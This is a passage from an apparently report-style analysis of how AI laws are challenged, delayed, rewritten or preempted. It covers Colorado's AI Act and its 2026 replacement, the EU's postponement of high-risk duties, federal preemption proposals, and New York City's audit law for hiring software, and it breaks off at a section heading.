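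Companies can also challenge state AI laws on grounds other than speech. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, was once a serious threat to internet regulation. In 1997 a federal judge in New York used it to block a state law against sending indecent material to minors online, because the law would in practice have governed websites across the country. An AI developer could make a similar argument, since it cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

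The argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated farmers outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the industry's suit, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid merely because its practical effects fall mostly outside the state. The law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, and the industry had not claimed otherwise.

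States can make the same reply about AI. A rule that covers every developer selling into the state does not favour local firms, and California could show this especially easily because many of the largest developers have their headquarters there. A developer could still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, because six justices in *Ross* preserved that test. It would need figures for the cost of compliance, though, and publishing documents costs little compared with rebuilding a barn. A company that wants to stop one state's rule from setting national practice has more to gain from persuading legislators to change it than from suing.

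## Laws rewritten before they take effect

A legislature can undo a law most easily before anyone has to obey it. Colorado replaced its AI Act less than seven weeks before the act's duties were due to begin. The European Union postponed the central duties of its own AI Act six days before they were due to begin, and no court had struck down either law.

### How a late start helps opponents

Legislators set distant effective dates to give companies and agencies time to prepare, but they also have a political reason. Sponsors can win over doubtful colleagues by promising that the law will not apply for a while.

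During the gap, however, companies are better able to fight over the law than the people it would help. A company that screens job applicants with software has to budget for lawyers and audits months ahead, so it knows roughly what the law will cost, and its trade association can take that figure to legislators. The applicants are much harder to organise. Those rejected by software usually don't know it, and the law that would require notice has not taken effect, so cancelling it would take away a protection they have never had.

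Policy feedback is political scientists' term for how a law, once in force, changes the interests and organisations that later defend or attack it. People who receive a benefit want to keep it, and officials who run a programme want it to continue. Before a law takes effect, nearly all the pressure comes from those who expect it to burden them.

Companies also have a reason to wait. Suppose a company can prepare early for $200,000, or in a rush for $300,000 once it is sure that the law will start. If it waits and the legislature cancels the law, it pays nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of cancellation is above one in three. But companies that wait are unready when the date approaches, and legislators hear that business cannot comply in time. Each postponement also makes the next one seem more likely, so even fewer companies prepare. Companies that did prepare have a reason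 to oppose cancellation, since it benefits their slower competitors.

A law can survive a long delay before it takes effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation became law in 2016 and applied two years later with its duties intact. However, it replaced privacy rules from 1995, so regulators and company privacy officers already existed, while most AI laws start without equivalents of either.

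### Colorado from 2024 to 2026

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems ("deployers") to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he expressed "reservations" and asked the sponsors to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026.

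Robert Rodriguez, the act's main author and the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, agreed that it needed work. He chaired a task force to look for a compromise and then proposed amendments, which failed in the regular session of 2025. Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to deal with a $783 million budget shortfall.

The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* follows that session closely, though the Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes the site and had a stake in the result. Rodriguez's new bill, SB 4, would have replaced much of the 2024 act with a duty to explain why an algorithm had, for example, denied someone a job interview. The sponsors believed they had a deal. Late on a Sunday, Rodriguez added joint and several liability, which would have let a person harmed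 by an AI decision recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Technology companies warned that no other state had such a rule and that development would move elsewhere. By Monday the bill was heading for defeat, so Rodriguez cut everything except a provision that delayed the 2024 act's start date to June 30, 2026. The Senate passed that version 32 to 2.

Several details of this episode fit the mechanism. The Boulder Chamber's policy director said that businesses were pausing expansions and reconsidering moves to Colorado. He gave no figures, but a legislator could not easily ignore the claim. School boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February, which made the opposition look broader than the technology industry. The law's supporters had a coalition of consumer advocates but no Coloradan who had already used the law. Representative Brianna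 Titone, who sponsored both the 2024 act and SB 4, took her name off SB 4. She said the companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make."

A work group backed by Polis proposed a full replacement for the 2024 act on March 17, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. xAI sued in April, arguing that parts of the act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act defined discrimination partly by its effects on protected groups but exempted systems that a company used to increase diversity, which gave xAI a basis for its equal protection claim. On April 24 the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.

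Colorado and xAI agreed to pause enforcement, and on April 27 a federal court issued an order that Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls a temporary restraining order. The act was still two months from taking effect, so there was no enforcement to stop, but the pause removed the pressure of the June deadline. The lawsuit may well have sped up the rewrite but probably did not cause it, since the work group had published its plan before xAI sued.

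After two years of failed attempts, Colorado replaced the law in thirteen days. Sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, both chambers had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The legislature's analysts had so little time that they labelled their cost estimate preliminary. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and several Republicans and Titone also sponsored the bill. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, eleven months after the original date.

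### What Colorado dropped and kept

The table compares the 2024 act with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Duty in the 2024 act | In the 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme (deployers) | Dropped |
| Carry out regular impact assessments (deployers) | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Dropped |
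| Tell people that a system is helping to decide about them | Kept; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Kept; within 30 days, with the system's role in plain language |
| Let the person correct wrong data | Kept; does not extend to scores or predictions |
| Offer human review | Kept; only as far as is "commercially reasonable" |
| Give deployers documentation about the system (developers) | Kept in a shorter form |
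| Keep records | Kept; at least three years |

The 2026 act also applies to fewer decisions. It covers a system only if the system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The act exempts most health-care decisions by hospitals and health plans, and it treats insurers as compliant if they follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms.

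Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 most companies get 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

Discrimination by algorithm remains illegal under Colorado's older civil rights law, and the new act clarifies that victims can use that law against developers as well as deployers. The act also settles the dispute that defeated SB 4 by having courts divide responsibility according to each company's share of the fault. A contract cannot shift a company's own share onto its business partner. Colorado therefore kept the remedy for discrimination that has already happened but dropped the duty to look for it in advance.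 This is a loss for rejected applicants, because one person rarely has the data to show that a system treats a whole group worse.

### The second gap

The new act recreates the conditions that weakened the old one. It orders the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the same day its duties begin, so companies may have almost no time to read the final rules before they take effect.

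Weiser's department published proposed rules on August 11 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. Technology, banking and other business groups objected at the hearing to the short time for implementation, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, or for duties that start in stages. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind anyone later. He has a point, since Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

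Business groups are also trying to narrow the act through its rules. Under the October draft, the department would presume that a system influenced a decision if a person looked at the system's output and reached the same result. The company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the person had reviewed the evidence independently. Crenshaw argued that the presumption treats agreement as influence, because a careful manager who reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger it every time. But without some presumption, a company could say that every decision was the manager's own, and the applicant would have no way to check.

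The draft would also make companies name the sources of a person's data, including particular data brokers and former employers, while the Chamber wants them to name only categories of sources. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, had already warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the August version would create more work than the statute suggests. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two allied consumer groups called the rules a positive step but complained that deployers could still avoid responsibility. Edelman expected organised groups to bargain over details at this stage while the public paid little attention, although here some consumer advocates are also taking part.

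The status of xAI's lawsuit is less clear. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement was suspended. But the legislature has since replaced the suspended act, and courts usually dismiss a challenge as moot once the disputed provisions are gone. To continue, xAI would probably have to challenge the new act, which mostly requires factual disclosures, the kind of rule that courts have been most willing to uphold.

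### The EU moves its own deadlines

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties start in stages. The strictest ordinary duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone tools for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or safety parts in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage risks, use good-quality data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight.

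On July 8, 2026, the EU adopted an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744. It came into force on July 27.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with two bans added from December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
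| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged, but existing generators got until December 2, 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems, stand-alone uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The new bans cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A company may not sell a system designed for either purpose. It also may not sell a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards. This second rule has a similar aim to Minnesota's "nudification" law, which a US appeals court has put on hold. The EU's version is more lenient toward careful companies and has been in force since the beginning of December.

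### The missing standards

The official reason for the delay is that companies did not have the technical standards they needed. The AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these phrases into procedures and tests. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, a company has to interpret the law itself, and an inspector may disagree.

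The European Commission had asked for the standards by spring 2025, and they were not ready a year later. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. According to the amendment's preamble, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation, but as Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards is not a neutral judge of whether late standards justify delaying the law.

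The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with outer limits in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states rejected this condition and fixed the dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. They chose the Commission's outer limits, so companies got the longest delay on offer. The change still matters because employees of the regulated companies sit on the committees that write the standards, and a movable date would have rewarded them for working slowly. Under a fixed date, slow work leaves their employers with less guidance when the duties begin. It could also lead to another request for delay in 2027.

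Part of the postponement will have permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the amendment, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Tools that need frequent redesign will lose the exemption sooner, which should limit the damage because AI changes quickly.

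### Retreat or correction

Supporters of Colorado's replacement law say it repairs one that nobody could have applied sensibly. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, James Coleman, the Senate president and a lead sponsor, credits years of work for a framework that protects consumers and is "reasonable for businesses to comply with". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has moved its attention from the technology to its real-world results, but the main thing the legislature removed was the duty to prevent discriminatory results.

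EPIC, a critic of the new act, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that it removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems, and leaves individuals unable to sue under it. EPIC adds that Governor Polis had supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. His support for the ban casts doubt on the view that the rewrite was only a drafting exercise.

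In August 2025, SB 4 was an attempt at a shorter, clearer bill that kept companies accountable for harm, and industry opposed it because of liability. This suggests that poor drafting was not the only problem. The complaints about paperwork were probably sincere, since Rodriguez shared some of them and school districts had no obvious reason to exaggerate on behalf of technology companies. But removing the duty of care went well beyond reducing paperwork. In Colorado, the evidence suggests that the changes to procedures were a correction and the removal of the central duty was a retreat.

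The European case looks more like correction so far. The high-risk duties are still in the text, and the amendment strengthened enforcement elsewhere by giving the EU's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine some AI providers. But lobbying also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

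More than a hundred civil society groups condemned the Commission's wider package of digital amendments, which also touched privacy law, as a rollback of rights. They could point to changes that missing standards do not explain. For example, the original act required companies to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, while the amended act only requires them to take measures to support that understanding. Lawyers advising companies read the amendment differently, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns readers not to treat it as a broad pause. Whether the amendment was a correction will depend mostly on what happens in December 2027. If the standards are ready and the duties begin then, the amendment will have postponed those duties by 16 months and exempted more systems.

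### Which duties came through

Colorado and the EU both kept their duties to disclose facts. Colorado kept notices, explanations and records, and the EU's transparency duties began on their original date, apart from the short extension for existing generators. These duties cost little, and a company can tell whether it has met them. Duties to find and reduce risk were less durable. Colorado abolished its impact assessments and the EU postponed its risk management rules, in each case after companies complained that they did not know how much they had to do to comply. New York also rewrote its frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, before its duties began.

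Both legislatures added narrow protections while cutting back broad ones. Colorado passed a chatbot safety act in the same session as SB 26-189, and both laws take effect on the same day. The EU's new bans began to apply less than five months after adoption. In both cases legislators could picture the victims, and at least for the bans they did not have to wait for a standard.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the main exception to this pattern, because the amendment did not change their start date. They require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, the type of duty that failed in Colorado. By July 2026 the rules had applied for almost a year, and a code of practice explaining how to comply was available before they took effect. They also bind only a few large companies, many of which had voluntarily published safety plans. Two cases are too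 few to tell which of these advantages mattered most.

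## Federal laws that displace state laws

Colorado's legislators chose not to keep their AI Act, but Congress can displace a state law against the state's wishes. By early December 2026, Congress had not displaced any state AI law, but members had been trying since May 2025, and state legislators now write their bills with that possibility in mind.

### Floors and ceilings

When Congress expressly preempts state law, it can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. A ceiling bars stricter state rules as well, so a company that obeys the federal rule has no further duties on that subject. Congress can also bar state rules without writing any of its own, which leaves the subject unregulated. Most preemption statutes include a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive.

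Congress cannot directly order states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because it gave orders to state governments and regulated no one else. A valid preemption clause must impose duties on private parties or give them rights. A federal safety statute easily meets this condition. A bare ban on state AI rules is more doubtful, though its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right to work free of state regulation. The Court explained the federal ban on state regulation of air fares in a similar way.

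### Spam and internet taxes

By 2003 more than thirty states had laws on unsolicited commercial e-mail, and California's new one was the strictest. From January 1, 2004, it would have barred companies from sending advertising e-mail to Californians who had not agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Direct marketers, who had earlier resisted a federal law, now had reason to want one. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law was due to start.

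CAN-SPAM lets a company send advertising e-mail without consent as long as it stops when the recipient asks, and recipients cannot sue under it. It displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial e-mail, except for rules against falsity or deception. California's rule requiring consent therefore never applied, while the weaker federal rule is nearly 23 years old. Courts spent years interpreting the exception for deception. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that it did not cover state claims over trivial errors in an e-mail's header, and judges later disagreed about how close to fraud a claim had to come.

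Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act. President Clinton signed it on October 21, 1998, as part of the same spending bill as COPA. For three years, while a commission studied the subject, the act barred states and cities from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online commerce. States that already taxed access could continue.

The ban was originally set to last three years. Congress renewed it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then several times for shorter periods, and made it permanent in February 2016. Apart from two lapses, it has been in force for 28 years. The exemption for the older state taxes ended in 2020. Some senators used the expiry dates to bargain for a law letting states collect sales tax from online shops, but few members wanted to be blamed for a new tax on internet bills.

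### The moratorium

The ten-year ban that House Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill resembled the tax law more than CAN-SPAM because it set no federal duties to replace the state ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use.

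A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern federal spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, the method Congress had used to get internet filters into libraries. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and the Senate removed the ban from the bill on July 1, 2025.

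The vote of 99 to 1 overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to lose, as Mayhew's theory of position-taking would predict. By November Republicans were circulating new preemption language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted it in the annual defence bill. That was a promising choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that bill, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. But Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

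### What the executive order changed

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, so a company that keeps obeying state law is not defying the order. Like a bill, the order is best judged by what people did because of it.

| Instruction | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
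| Attorney general: form a task force to challenge state AI laws | Formed on January 9, 2026; joined xAI's case against Colorado; no court ruling on its theories |
| Commerce Department: list burdensome state laws by March 11 | Overdue |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | Weakened by the missing list |
| Federal Trade Commission: explain when federal law displaces state AI laws, by March 11 | Proposed statement on July 1; EPIC disputes the agency's authority |
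| White House advisers: recommend a preemption statute | Framework published on March 20; not enacted |

The attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026) repeats the order's grounds for suing states. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The first argument has been harder to win since the Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling. The second requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state's, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The third can cover almost anything. When the department intervened in Colorado, it relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

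The order ties the loss of broadband money to the Commerce Department's list. States can lose only "non-deployment" funds, the part of their federal broadband grants left after paying to build networks. Without the list, legislators cannot tell which laws would cost their state money. This uncertainty might discourage a cautious state from passing any AI law, but it also makes the threat easier to dismiss as time passes.

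The Federal Trade Commission has a more inventive theory, based on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. It argues that a state law requiring a developer to alter accurate answers would force the developer to deceive its users, so federal law would override it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the commission voted. A court would also have to find that the state law requires false answers, which a duty to test for discrimination does not obviously do.

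So far the order has mostly declared a position. The possible exception is Colorado, where the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against an act that the state was already preparing to replace.

Evidence from other states is mixed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. New York University's mid-year count found slightly fewer new AI laws than in 2025, and ten fewer states passing them. Four of those ten could be the states that hold no regular session in even years. The order may explain some of the remaining decline, but a total cannot show how much.

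### The frontier bills

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have replaced state duties with federal ones. The largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire a licensed outside auditor within a year and every six months after that. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

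The draft barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It did not cover general laws or rules on how people use or sell AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed California's training data law, AB 2013, among the laws the draft would preempt. The document also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which does not appear to differ legally from preempting them.

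The draft would have required more frequent and more closely supervised audits than those three states' laws do. But the Future of Privacy Forum found that it would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The forum also doubted that the draft's distinction between development and use would hold. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that forced changes to a model's training might not.

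In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause covers only new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and its savings clauses protect state rules on children, procurement and businesses that use AI. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Trahan's office still promised a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws.

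The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, according to a later release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, still opposed the preemption and complained that the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected employees from retaliation.

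Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills had the FRONTIER Act's three main elements of transparency, incident reporting and outside audits.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of talks on a tougher bill between Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that month, asking for binding federal standards that left states free to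 go further.

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new plan that called for "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws more protective than the federal one. On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

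| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Stage in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium (May 2025) | Ceiling on nearly all AI rules for ten years, with no federal duties | Senate struck it out |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Ceiling on rules about developing models, for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Ceiling on three kinds of duty for developers | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
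| Senate talks (September 2026) | Ceiling, scope unsettled | No public text when reported |
| Trahan's new plan (November 2026) | Floor | Summary of planned provisions |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Floor | Outline; text to come |

### One national rule or state experiment

One argument for a single federal rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's rule about training affects everyone who uses the model. If California writes that rule, people in Ohio cannot vote out the legislators responsible, but they can vote for members of Congress. Complying with many state laws also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, a point the attorney general's memo makes about start-ups. The federal government has resources that states lack, including secret intelligence about weapons and a centre in the Commerce Department that tests advanced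 models. Without these, a state regulator would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Supporters also expect economic gains. S&P Global (2025) reports a forecast by the trade group CCIA that preemption would help the federal budget by lowering procurement costs and raising tax revenue. CCIA represents companies that would benefit, and the added revenue depends on how much growth state rules would prevent. The durability argument is stronger. Obernolte and Trahan said that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties", and a law with sponsors from both parties is less likely to be repealed when control of Congress changes.

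Defenders of state laws argue that Congress has debated AI safety for years without passing a general statute, so removing state rules could leave none. The states have also done useful drafting work. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's frontier provisions closely tracked the state laws it would have displaced. A mistake in one state does limited damage, and Colorado could drop the duties it came to regret without waiting for a national majority. With many state attorneys general, enforcement also does not depend on one president's priorities.

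The patchwork of state laws may be less varied than its critics suggest, since by Hayden's count only 12 states regulate AI developers or the businesses that use AI. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and keep states from addressing new harms. The draft's three-year limit might not have reassured him, since the internet tax ban also began with a three-year limit and later became permanent.

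Much of this disagreement depends on facts that could change. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if one state required developers to publish safety tests that another state wanted kept secret. It would be weaker if Congress passed a statute and then did not update it for a decade while models improved. The type of law matters too, because a rule about training a model affects the whole country, while a rule about how a Denver landlord screens tenants mostly affects Colorado.

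Under a federal floor, companies may still have to follow many different state laws, which is part of their complaint. Someone must also decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. This is easy for deadlines, since 72 hours is shorter than 15 days. It is harder if a state requires one audit a year by an auditor the state picks, while federal law requires two by a licensed firm the developer picks. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide as one of the unsettled points in Trahan's plan.

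### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House is now unlikely to pass a broad federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules, but the result does not guarantee a federal floor, which states could exceed. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if no Democrat defected, that would require at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the possible veto as a reason for Congress to choose lighter rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible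 Approach*.

A deadlock would leave state laws in place. States would probably also pass more of them, because Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question asked about both together, so the result does not show how many of those voters cared about safety and how many about electricity bills.

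Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The lame-duck session is their last chance for some time to pass a federal ceiling on state AI laws while they set the agenda, but they would need at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. The year-end defence bill is again the obvious place to attach one. In November, members of both parties were pushing to use that bill to tighten controls on AI chip sales to China. No preemption clause had become law by the first week of December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets, including the FRONTIER Act, will have to be reintroduced.

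### Writing state laws under threat

Federal pressure can stop a state bill without having legal force. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed HB 286, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, failed. Republican legislatures have more political reason than New York's to listen to a Republican president.

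The threat of preemption also affects which subjects states regulate. In the December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety or on the states' own use of AI, and the FRONTIER Act's savings clauses protect similar laws. Legislators who want a law to last therefore have a reason to write one on child safety. States passed fourteen companion chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, which fits this explanation, but pressure from worried parents would probably have produced many of them anyway.

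The wording of a federal law also affects which state laws it displaces. If Congress displaces only rules on developing models, a state can still regulate the company that offers the finished product. For example, it could require a chatbot to respond safely to a user who mentions suicide, without specifying how the developer trains it. The developer might still have to retrain the model to comply, and a court would then have to decide whether the law regulates development. Judges faced a similar problem with CAN-SPAM, when people sued under state deception laws over e-mails that the federal act otherwise allowed.

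States can protect their rules by making them consistent, since Congress then has less reason to replace them. California's frontier law, for instance, lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. But states that copy each other learn less from trying different approaches.

Strict state laws can push Congress toward weaker or stronger rules. California's spam law helped bring about a weaker federal rule. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill that required outside audits, and the federal draft that appeared within weeks required audits too. Obernolte and Trahan had surely been working on their 269-page draft for much longer than that, so Illinois may not have given them the idea. But when they had to defend the requirement to companies, they could point to a state legislature that had already voted for audits.

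## Laws that stay in force and are barely followed

Some laws last because they are weak, since companies have little reason to fight a law that costs them almost nothing. On a list of statutes in force, these laws look as successful as the ones people obey. Researchers have closely studied one such AI law, New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants.

### How companies define obedience

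The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not define it or list the steps an employer should take to avoid it. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with things a company could point to, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy and a grievance procedure. In a 1992 article drawing on a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that companies adopted these structures largely to look lawful, while managers could go on hiring and promoting much as before. Outsiders find this symbolic compliance hard to recognise, because some equal opportunity offices did change whom companies hired.

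The company practices then influenced the law. Once most large employers had a grievance procedure, judges began to treat having one as a sign of fair treatment. Lauren Edelman and her colleagues later coded about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these procedures without asking whether they worked. Murray Edelman's theory of reassurance explains why the public stops watching after a law passes, and Lauren Edelman's research describes what companies can then do with a vague law.

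### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or sort people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask to be assessed another way, but employers do not have to agree unless another law requires it.

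For each sex and racial group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the software selected by the share for the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign that a hiring method may be discriminatory.

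Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that the law does not require an employer to act when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. But older discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure would help a rejected applicant sue. The city's penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper not to publish it.

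### How employers fall outside the law

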